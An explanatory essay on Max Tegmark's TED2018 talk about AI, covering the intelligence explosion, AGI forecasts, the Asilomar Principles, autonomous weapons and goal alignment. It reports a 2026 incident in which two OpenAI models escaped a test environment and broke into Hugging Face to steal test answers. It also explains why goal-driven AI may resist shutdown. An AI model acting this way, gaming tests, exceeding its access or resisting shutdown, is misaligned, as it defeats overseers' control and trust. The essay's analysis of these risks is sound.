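# Max Tegmark's TED2018 talk "How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI"

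## What does Tegmark argue, and was he right about how powerful AI would become?

The physicist Max Tegmark gave the talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* at the TED2018 conference in Vancouver in April 2018. Tegmark is a professor at MIT who made his name in cosmology. He is also president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technology. The talk condenses his 2017 book *Life 3.0*.

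Tegmark builds the talk around a comparison he borrows from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and another co-founder of the institute. Tallinn likes to compare artificial intelligence to a rocket, which needs a powerful engine but also a crew that can steer and knows where it wants to go. On power, Tegmark argues that AI may come to match and then surpass people at every task. On steering, he argues that people must work out beforehand what could go wrong, because they may get only one try with a technology this powerful. He also describes a "wisdom race" between technology and the wisdom to manage it, and cites a list of principles from a conference at Asilomar in California. On destination, he asks what kind of society people want if they succeed, and says he prefers "friendly AI", a very capable AI whose goals match human ones. He closes by saying that people can either be complacent,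 trusting that every new technology turns out well and drifting into obsolescence, or be ambitious and decide where to go.

Much of Tegmark's argument depends on his claim about how powerful AI will become. If AI were going to stall well short of human ability, controlling it would be an ordinary product safety problem, and people could put off deciding what kind of future they want with it.

### The rising sea

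Tegmark starts with a history of life in three stages, based on how much of itself an organism can redesign. He calls its body "hardware" and what it knows "software." Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution shapes both and a bacterium learns nothing in its lifetime. Humans are Life 2.0, because they inherit their bodies but learn much of their software, such as languages and job skills. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, would design its hardware as well. Tegmark allows that artificial knees and pacemakers may have brought people to 2.1, and in his book *Life 3.0* he puts mice at 1.1, since they learn a good deal but lose most of it when they die. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on these stages. They mainly prepare the audience to think of AI as a possible successor in the history of life rather than as a tool.

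Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, regardless of whether the thinker is conscious or what it is made of. He calls the belief that only flesh can be smart "carbon chauvinism". Because goals differ so much, intelligence in this sense is a set of abilities, and "smarter than us" has a clear meaning only for a machine that is better than us at nearly all of them.

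Tegmark's main example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. It started with the rules of a game and a neural network with random settings, and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. The network proposed moves and estimated who would win, and a search through possible continuations improved on its proposals. The network then trained on the improved moves and the final results, which made it a stronger player for the next round. AlphaZero went on to beat the best existing software at Go and chess. Tegmark is most impressed that it thereby beat the AI researchers who had spent decades handcrafting such software.

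That is good evidence that a general learning method can replace hand-built expertise, but weaker evidence about the rest of human work, because a board game has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that can run day and night. Learning this way also takes a lot of data. AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life, according to a note in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts.

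To ask how far such progress could go, Tegmark pictures a landscape of tasks in which height is how hard a task is for AI to do at human level, and the rising sea level is what AI can do today. He jokes that the obvious advice is to avoid careers at the waterfront. The picture comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in the late 1990s put arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He thought the peaks might go under within another half century. One weakness of the picture as a forecasting tool is that people mostly learn how hard a task is for AI only when AI can do it.

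If the sea covers everything, the result is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tegmark defines in the talk as AI that matches human intelligence at all tasks. The definition in *Life 3.0* covers only cognitive tasks, so a machine could meet it and still be unable to help a frail person out of bed.

Tegmark argues that AGI, which would match people at all tasks, would also match them at AI research. AI would then do most of the work of improving AI, and each better system would be a better researcher. Progress might no longer take years, as it does with human researchers. This is the "intelligence explosion", an idea that the statistician I. J. Good set out in the 1960s, and it would end in superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people in all ways.

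Tegmark calls this a controversial possibility, and it is only a possibility, because self-improvement does not have to speed up. Suppose the rate of progress grows with current ability A as A^k. The time ability takes to double is then proportional to A^(1−k). If k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which produces an intelligence explosion. If k equals 1, the doubling time stays constant. If k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI is doing all the research, because the remaining problems get harder faster than the AI gets better at solving them. Tegmark offers no argument in the talk about which case holds.

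### Will there always be jobs for humans?

Tegmark says that people who expect there always to be jobs that humans can do better than machines are "simply saying" that AGI will never come. Taken literally, this is true by definition, because AGI would match people at all tasks. The only exceptions are jobs in which being human is part of the service, such as sitting on a jury. Tegmark grants that a society might choose to keep some human jobs anyway.

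But many people who say there will always be jobs mean that there will always be *paid work*, which does not require humans to be better than AI at anything. Economists since David Ricardo have explained why with comparative advantage, the idea that more gets produced when each worker does the task for which that worker gives up the least other output.

A machine that can write 100 reports or make 10 care visits in an hour is far better at both than a person who can manage only one report or one visit. But each visit the machine makes takes time in which it could have written ten reports, while a person making the same visit gives up only one. If people want 100 visits, and 10 machine-hours and 100 human hours are available, the machines could spend all their time on the visits while the humans write 100 reports. If the humans make the visits instead, the machines can write 1,000 reports.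 People get the same care and ten times as many reports, so humans have work even in a world with AGI.

Their wages could still fall, because nobody will pay a person more for a visit than a machine visit of the same quality costs. If machine time rents for $500 an hour and a machine visit costs $50, a person who makes one visit an hour can earn up to $50 an hour. If machines become plentiful and the rent drops to $20, a machine visit costs $2, and the person can earn at most $2 an hour. The person's comparative advantage is unchanged, and the wage buys as many reports as before because reports have become cheaper too. But it buys far less food and housing unless those prices have fallen just as far, and they depend on land and energy that machines also use.

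The economists' reply holds, but comparative advantage protects wages only while machine time stays scarce. Tegmark makes much the same point in *Life 3.0*, where two horses look at an automobile in 1900 and assure each other that new jobs for horses will turn up, as they always have. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

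### Do most AI researchers expect AGI within decades?

Tegmark says so twice, and credits "recent surveys". In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the largest survey at the time. In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is somewhat more demanding than Tegmark's AGI. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years.

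Grace and colleagues also asked some of the researchers a nearly identical question about jobs, namely when all *occupations* would be fully automatable. The 50% date for this question was later, at 122 years away. AI Impacts published the plain medians, which show the same gap.

| Median answer, in years from 2016 | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 15 | 40 | 100 |
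| The job of surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| The job of AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Every occupation | 50 | 90 | 200 |

These answers are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date in the last row should not be later than the date in the first. Other differences in wording also changed the forecasts. When asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, the median researcher gave a date 40 years away, but when asked for the chance in 40 years, the median answer was 30%. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to master all tasks in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Probably few of these people had a settled forecast before they saw the questionnaire.

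"Within decades" therefore describes the answers about tasks fairly but the answers about occupations poorly. "Most" is an overstatement in either case, because a median of 40 years means that about half the respondents thought the chance would not reach 50% until later than that.

The sample seems sound. Earlier polls had relied heavily on enthusiasts. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh noted that 72 of the 170 people in a well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had come from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were leading experts. When Walsh put a similar question to a broader group, the median year for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, close to the 2057 that Grace and colleagues got from the same kind of question.

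Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, drew a more sceptical conclusion from his own poll. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society in March 2016 when "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Apart from the 25% who chose never, these answers don't contradict Tegmark, because Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which lies beyond AGI, and "more than 25 years" covers both 30 years and 300. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known voices warning about advanced AI, chose "more than 25 years".

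The researchers were more skeptical of an intelligence explosion than of AGI. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching the human level. AI Impacts reports that the median was 50% for this happening within thirty years.

### Brooks's case for a much later date

Tegmark names one sceptic, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once led MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot. Tegmark says Brooks expects AGI to be hundreds of years away. That matches the estimate of 2200 that Brooks gave the writer Martin Ford later in 2018.

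Brooks also published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, three months before the talk, and has graded himself every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he explains the thinking behind them. He argues that new research ideas, hype, large deployments and changes in the whole economy each move at their own speed, and that people wrongly assume the fast ones set the pace for the slow ones. He adds that what is easy for humans is still very hard for robots. A four-year-old can cross a cluttered house and climb a single step, but he knew of no home robot that had done this, even in a laboratory. He admits that he did not foresee large language models, the technology behind chatbots, though he had predicted that some "next big thing" would arrive in 2023 at the earliest.

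In his July update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) does not change his long-range dates. He expects no AI with the ongoing existence of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. He also notes that driverless taxis still rely on remote staff to help when they get stuck.

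These are serious observations, and they concern locomotion and hand-eye coordination, which Moravec placed on the peaks. But much of the scorecard covers products on sale, while AGI is defined by what machines *can* do. A laboratory could have AGI years before anyone could buy a robot nurse.

Brooks's latest essay, *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026), published on 8 November, is more guarded about dates. He grants neural networks and reinforcement learning "tremendous success after success" but compares them to steam, which transformed the world for two centuries and was the wrong technology for aeroplanes. He argues that current methods may reach a similar limit and that replacements take decades of work, but writes that "we do not know" when that limit might come. The analogy gives no reason to expect it soon. It also assumes that humans will go on doing the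 decades of work, although AI, unlike steam engines, may help design its own successors.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Since the talk, researchers have moved their forecasts earlier, though their answers still depend on how the question is worded. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the date by which they gave even odds of automating all occupations fell from 2164 in a 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023. The date for all tasks was about 70 years earlier, in the 2040s. The 2016 respondents had also underestimated progress in language. They expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots were doing students' homework by early 2023.

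AGI in the talk's sense has not arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, ruled it out for 2026 and 2027. Brooks's robots are reason enough to think that "all tasks" is still some way off. Tegmark can still be right about "within decades" even if Marcus is right about 2027.

The evidence on automating AI research is more telling, because the intelligence explosion depends on it. In 2016 the median respondent gave the job of AI researcher no chance of being automated within ten years and a 50% chance within fifty, by 2066. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher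 by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often these agents finish a job without help. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI maintains that humans are still central to the work.

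This is an early stage of the feedback loop that Tegmark described, with people still involved. In September OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents produced, and that people still chose the research priorities. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. If agents did 80% of a research project instantly, the remaining 20% would still take as long as before, so the project would go only five times faster. At 99% it would go a hundred times faster. Because most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few per cent, doubling the success rate in seven months is impressive but is not enough to judge how near an explosion is. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief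 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is worried enough about the pace to want a voluntary slowdown across the industry.

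## How does he propose to steer AI, and have the Asilomar Principles worked?

Tegmark says people have so far learned to manage dangerous inventions by making mistakes. They discovered fire, had many accidents and invented the fire extinguisher. They built cars, crashed them, and added traffic lights, seat belts and airbags. He argues that people can no longer win the "wisdom race" this way, because one mistake with nuclear weapons or AGI might be the last, and that they have to plan ahead and get things right the first time.

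This follows only if some mistakes with AGI would be beyond repair and smaller mistakes won't come first and teach people how to avoid them. Tegmark doesn't discuss the second condition in the talk, and his own example of nuclear weapons is mixed evidence for it. The American and Soviet governments did learn from a near miss, setting up a direct line between them after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but they were lucky to get the chance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report*, the institute gave its first Future of Life Award to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to let his submarine's captain fire a nuclear weapon at American ships during that crisis. Such luck runs out eventually. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance over a century would be 63%.

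Lawmakers also learn slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the AI race he describes.

### Safety engineering and the Apollo programme

Tegmark says that people sometimes accuse him of "Luddite scaremongering", and he replies that MIT calls it safety engineering. Before Apollo 11, NASA systematically thought through what could go wrong in putting people on top of explosive fuel tanks and sending them where nobody could help them. Tegmark credits this work for the mission's success.

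That history also includes the Apollo 1 cabin fire, which killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal on the ground on 27 January 1967. The cabin was full of pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely, and the hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. NASA had classed the rehearsal as non-hazardous because the rocket's tanks were empty, and its engineers had missed the danger in the cabin. NASA flew no crew for the next 20 months, while it replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards within seconds, removed flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin's atmosphere for launch.

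Apollo 11 therefore owed its success to a fatal mistake as well as to foresight. Tegmark's argument still holds, because the Apollo 1 fire killed three people and left everyone else alive to investigate. But if NASA's engineers could overlook a hazard like that, any list of what can go wrong with AGI will have gaps too, so a sensible plan also has to include trials in which unforeseen failures stay small.

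### The case for learning by gradual deployment

Tegmark's main opponents think that society can keep learning from mistakes if it introduces AI gradually. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where errors have serious consequences. That leaves time to find and fix failures. They want governments to invest in resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on them.

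OpenAI has moved towards a similar position. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company said it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, and so treated early systems such as GPT-2 more cautiously than their abilities seemed to require. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly capable systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

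This works only if we can survive the mistakes and have time to learn from each one. Narayanan and Kapoor believe we will, but partly because they don't expect the kind of superintelligence Tegmark describes. If he is right about the intelligence explosion, the time between new systems will shrink just as the mistakes become more dangerous.

An incident in July 2026 provided evidence for both sides. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. That response showed resilience. But one of the models was a research prototype that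 OpenAI never meant to release, and people can't learn from gradual deployment about a system that does damage before it is deployed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that AI development might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So people who favour resilience may also need a slower pace, because resilience takes time to build.

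### How the 23 principles came about

Tegmark's institute tried to help people's wisdom in managing AI keep up with its growing power by getting researchers to agree on principles. In January 2017 it brought 146 people to Asilomar, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the businessmen Elon Musk and Larry Page.

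The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar Principles were drafted. The organisers collected views from reports on AI's opportunities and threats and condensed them into a list. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups debated the wording, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled everyone on each version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

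That threshold probably explains why the text is so general. Both company heads and their critics had to accept each principle, and none of the 23 contains an amount or a deadline. The first five concern research, including its funding and culture. The next thirteen, on ethics and values, cover subjects such as safety, privacy, weapons and value alignment. The last five deal with longer-term issues such as superintelligence.

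In the institute's annual report, Tegmark wrote that the principles had "real teeth" because they mention recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and existential risk, and leading researchers signed them anyway. This was progress over the institute's 2015 open letter, which contained only vague language about keeping AI beneficial. But nobody can enforce the principles, so "real teeth" overstates their force.

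By the end of 2017, 1,273 AI researchers had signed the Asilomar Principles, and 5,720 people have now signed in total. They include Musk, Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. California's legislature unanimously endorsed the principles in August 2018 (Future of Life Institute, 2018), but the resolution was not binding.

### What do the three principles in the talk require?

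Tegmark picks out three principles and makes each sound stronger than it is. He says people should avoid "an arms race and lethal autonomous weapons". Such weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Principle 18 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Two countries could hold these weapons in agreed numbers and still comply. Tegmark adds that most AI researchers want a ban. Thousands of them did sign a 2015 letter against offensive autonomous weapons, but their signatures don't show what most AI researchers think.

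Tegmark wants to "mitigate AI-fueled income inequality", but the signatories of Principle 15 agreed only that prosperity from AI should be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". If a driver's income rose from $40,000 to $42,000 and an investor's from $1 million to $10 million, both would benefit, but the gap between them would grow more than tenfold. Tegmark's standard in the talk, that everyone should be better off, allows the same outcome.

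He also calls for "much more" investment in AI safety research. Under Principle 2, investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, including research in law and economics, but a company that spent a thousandth of its budget this way could claim to have complied. The institute itself spent about $2 million on the field in 2017, most of it on grants to 37 research teams.

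### What did critics object to?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist whom the institute had invited to a conference in 2015, refused to sign because the principles required too little openness. Principles 7 and 8 require explanations only when AI causes harm or plays a part in court decisions. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) argues that developers should tell everyone what each advanced AI system is for and how it works. Hibbard argued that people disagree about what "human values" are, and that without transparency they have to trust a technology elite to decide for them. He was especially worried that advertisers or politicians could pay to influence children through the AI companions they learn to talk with.

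Others reply that openness would help criminals build dangerous AI and take away honest developers' competitive advantage. Hibbard thought the stakes outweighed the lost advantage. As for criminals, he argued that data matter more than algorithms, and that governments could detect secret projects by their heavy use of processors and electricity. Detection is a weaker safeguard now, because training a leading model takes enormous computing power but running a stolen copy takes far less. But the danger comes mostly from revealing how a system works, and a company can publish what it wants a system to do without helping anyone copy it. Anthropic now does this, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, commended it.

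Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed the principles but had misgivings about number 19, which says to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. He agreed with it as a scientist, but disliked its hint that superhuman AI was close, which he thought would distract people from job losses and from terrorists using AI to kill. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, defended the principle by comparing it to cryptography, where people plan for the worst case. If AI turns out weaker than that, he argued, they will still be in great shape.

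Yampolskiy's answer overlooks that preparation takes money and attention that could go to the problems Weld raised. But only 5 of the 23 principles are in the longer-term group, so the list hardly neglects the present. Weld was also much less worried about an AI that decides by itself to do harm than about one in the hands of a terrorist. An AI did attack Hugging Face on its own initiative, though on a far smaller scale than Weld had in mind.

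Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, who study how societies govern new technology, objected to leaving such questions to invited experts. In a *Guardian* article of February 2017, they called for "messy, democratic discussions" about the future of AI. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) makes a similar criticism based on the history of Asilomar. In 1975, about 140 scientists and a handful of lawyers and journalists met there to agree on safeguards for genetic engineering. These safeguards became the basis of American funding guidelines a year later. The meeting concentrated on laboratory safety, but when genetically modified food became controversial in the 1990s, the public had ethical and commercial concerns that containment rules could not settle. At a follow-up meeting 25 years after the first, participants agreed that the original model no longer worked.

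Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the 1975 meeting, credited its success to its narrow focus on risks that technical experts could do something about. That is a good defence of the meeting but a poor one of the AI principles, which also cover human dignity and the distribution of wealth, where AI researchers have no special expertise. The institute invited the public to sign the principles, and more than 50,000 people took part in its survey on superintelligence, but the public had no say in the principles' wording.

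### Has the world avoided an arms race in autonomous weapons?

The better test of the Asilomar Principles is what governments and companies have done since, although nobody can know what they would have done without the principles.

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to spend two more years working on rules for autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules will be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks took place under a weapons convention whose 128 member states can each block a decision. The meeting's chair called the agreement a significant achievement, but Tegmark complained that states were content to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year",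 as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists say armies have already used drones that can strike targets independently, but only in a few places. There is still time for rules to matter, though the countries that would have to restrain themselves don't want binding ones.

Tegmark bases his hope for a ban on an analogy with biology and chemistry, which he says people use mainly for medicine because biologists and chemists pushed successfully for bans on biological and chemical weapons. The bans can't be the whole reason, since far more people want medicines than want these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk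 and killed more than 60 people. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has worked better than the ban on biological weapons because it provides for inspections. By 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, though Syria had used chemical weapons even after joining. Autonomous weapons seem closer to biological weapons, because a software update can make a remote-controlled drone autonomous, and an inspector may see no difference. Militaries also have more reason to want them. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because its military had little use for them, whereas a drone that needs no radio link can keep attacking when the enemy jams the signal. A ban on autonomous weapons could still help, since even the Soviet Union had to hide its biological weapons program, but the precedent suggests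 that a ban is unlikely to be effective without some means of inspection.

Tegmark also expected AI researchers to resist military work, as biologists and chemists had. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use of their AI, although Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons. Tegmark said of the companies' attitude, "Boy oh boy has that changed," according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

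### Have AI companies avoided a race?

Under principle 5, teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". This is hard because companies face a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but each gains by racing, whatever the others do.

For the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, which Musk founded, was one of three companies to fail. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, no company got higher than a D+ in the grade table published by the Future of Life Institute.

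The institute campaigns on these risks and chose a panel that largely shares its concerns, so a different panel might have given higher grades. Mistral, which came last, says the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. The more damaging finding, which doesn't depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause by themselves if their AI approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Principle 5, which Google DeepMind's head, Hassabis, signed, was meant to prevent this.

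There has been more cooperation since then. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, staff at rival companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because no company or country could easily do so alone, but it did not propose slowing down yet. In September, state lawmakers went further in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), urging the companies to agree on a joint framework for pacing immediately.

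### Are there strict controls on self-improving AI?

The staff statement is also evidence about principle 22, under which AI systems that could rapidly improve themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Nine years after Asilomar, the people building such systems wrote in it that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Governments can restrict AI companies to some extent, as when Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks earlier in 2026 to comply with American export controls. But those controls limited who could use the models, while self-improvement would happen inside the company.

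Amodei has made the most concrete proposals for controlling it. In September, he called for companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). At the end of November, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pointed out that Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. Anthropic is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

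The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, and probably less, because older models could continue the research during each wait. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, enough time to investigate a serious failure and perhaps to pass a law. Such a waiting period would be the first measure that could be called "strict" in the sense of principle 22, but an American law would not bind developers in China.

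## Can machines be given human goals, and which future should they serve?

A waiting period helps only if developers use the time to make the next AI safer. For Tegmark, much of that work is goal alignment, which means making an AI's goals match human goals. He says the real threat from AGI is competence, rather than the malice shown in silly Hollywood films. A very capable AI with the wrong goal could do as much harm as one that hates people.

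In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from chapter 7 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) argues from his definition of intelligence that a superintelligence will prevail over people. If intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals, a superintelligence is by definition better at accomplishing its goals than people are at accomplishing theirs. He suggests that doubters try to beat a chess engine. The definition doesn't quite prove the conclusion, because even the best chess engine can't win with only a king. A superintelligence would likewise need machines, money or influence to carry out its plans, though it would presumably be good at getting them.

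### What happened to the rhino

Tegmark's example in the talk is the West African black rhino. He says people drove it extinct because they were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals, not because they hated rhinos.

Poachers shot these rhinos for their horns, which buyers wanted for traditional medicine and dagger handles. Conservationists declared the subspecies extinct in 2011. The case does show that people can wipe out an animal without malice, but the killing was not a side effect, because the poachers wanted part of the rhino's body.

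An AI would have little reason to hunt people for their atoms, because all human bodies together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. That is the motive in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, retold by Tegmark in *Life 3.0*, about a superintelligence that turns everything into paper clips. An AI would be more likely to harm people because they occupy land, use energy and might switch it off. Tegmark's example of people who flood anthills to build hydroelectric dams, without giving the ants a thought, is closer to this danger.

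Hunters had reduced the southern white rhino to fewer than a hundred animals by about 1900, but there are now more than 15,000 because enough people decided to protect it. The fate of both kinds of rhino depended on human goals, and the rhinos had no say. Tegmark wants people to avoid being in that position.

### Can an AI learn what people want?

Tegmark divides goal alignment into three tasks: making an AI learn human goals, adopt them and retain them.

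Tegmark illustrates why goals are hard to learn with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. If the car takes this literally, the passenger arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. People don't state most of their preferences because these seem too obvious to mention, so an AI has to know a lot about the world to infer them.

One approach is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine learns which behaviour earns the most of it. In the inverse version, the machine observes behaviour and works out which goals would explain it. Tegmark imagines an AI watching a firefighter carry a baby out of a burning building. The AI could infer that she went in to save the child or that she was cold and wanted to get warm.

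More observations help the AI choose between these two explanations. Suppose it gives them even odds, and then sees her stay outside a burning building that she knows is empty. If a rescuer would do that nine times in ten, and someone looking for warmth only one time in ten, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of rescue. A second observation like it makes them 81 to 1.

But people often fail to do what they want. An AI that overlooked this would conclude that the loser of a chess game meant to lose and that smokers want lung cancer. To infer goals from behaviour, an AI also has to know what mistakes people make, and it can't always tell a mistake from an odd preference by behaviour alone.

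In practice, AI has become quite good at understanding requests. Today's chatbots learned from vast amounts of human writing and rarely misunderstand a request like the passenger's.

### Can it adopt those goals?

Understanding a goal is not the same as sharing it. Tegmark points out that people know perfectly well what their least favourite politicians want.

Tegmark thinks developers may have little time to give an AI their goals. At first the AI is too limited to understand those goals. Later it understands them but may be powerful enough to stop anyone from changing the goals it already has. Children spend years able to understand their parents and still open to persuasion, but he warns that an AI might pass through this stage in days or hours.

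That estimate assumes a very fast intelligence explosion. Developers have been retraining chatbots that understand human goals fairly well since at least 2023, so the period has already lasted years. Some researchers hope to extend it indefinitely through "corrigibility", which means designing an AI not to resist when people switch it off or change its goals. Developers could then correct their mistakes even in a superintelligence.

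### Would it keep them?

An AI must also keep its goals as it improves itself. Tegmark borrows an argument from Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that this should happen automatically, because an AI that gave up its goal would be less likely to achieve it. Similarly, few people would accept a brain implant that made them cleverer if they knew it would also make them want to kill their loved ones.

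The same reasoning explains why almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself. If an AI cares only about its goal, it does better to keep running whenever being switched off would make it less likely to achieve that goal. In Tegmark's example, a robot in a computer game has only one goal, to save sheep from a wolf. The robot can't save sheep after running into a bomb, so it has a reason to avoid bombs. It also has a reason to pick up a potion that makes it faster and a gun to shoot the wolf.

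The argument does not apply to an AI whose goal is to destroy itself, or to a program that has no concept of being switched off, which is how Tegmark described AlphaZero in *Max Tegmark*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The gap between p and q also matters. If resisting shutdown raises the chance of success only from 94% to 95%, a small penalty for resisting can outweigh the gain. An AI with an open-ended goal, such as minimising harm to humanity, has far more to gain by staying on.

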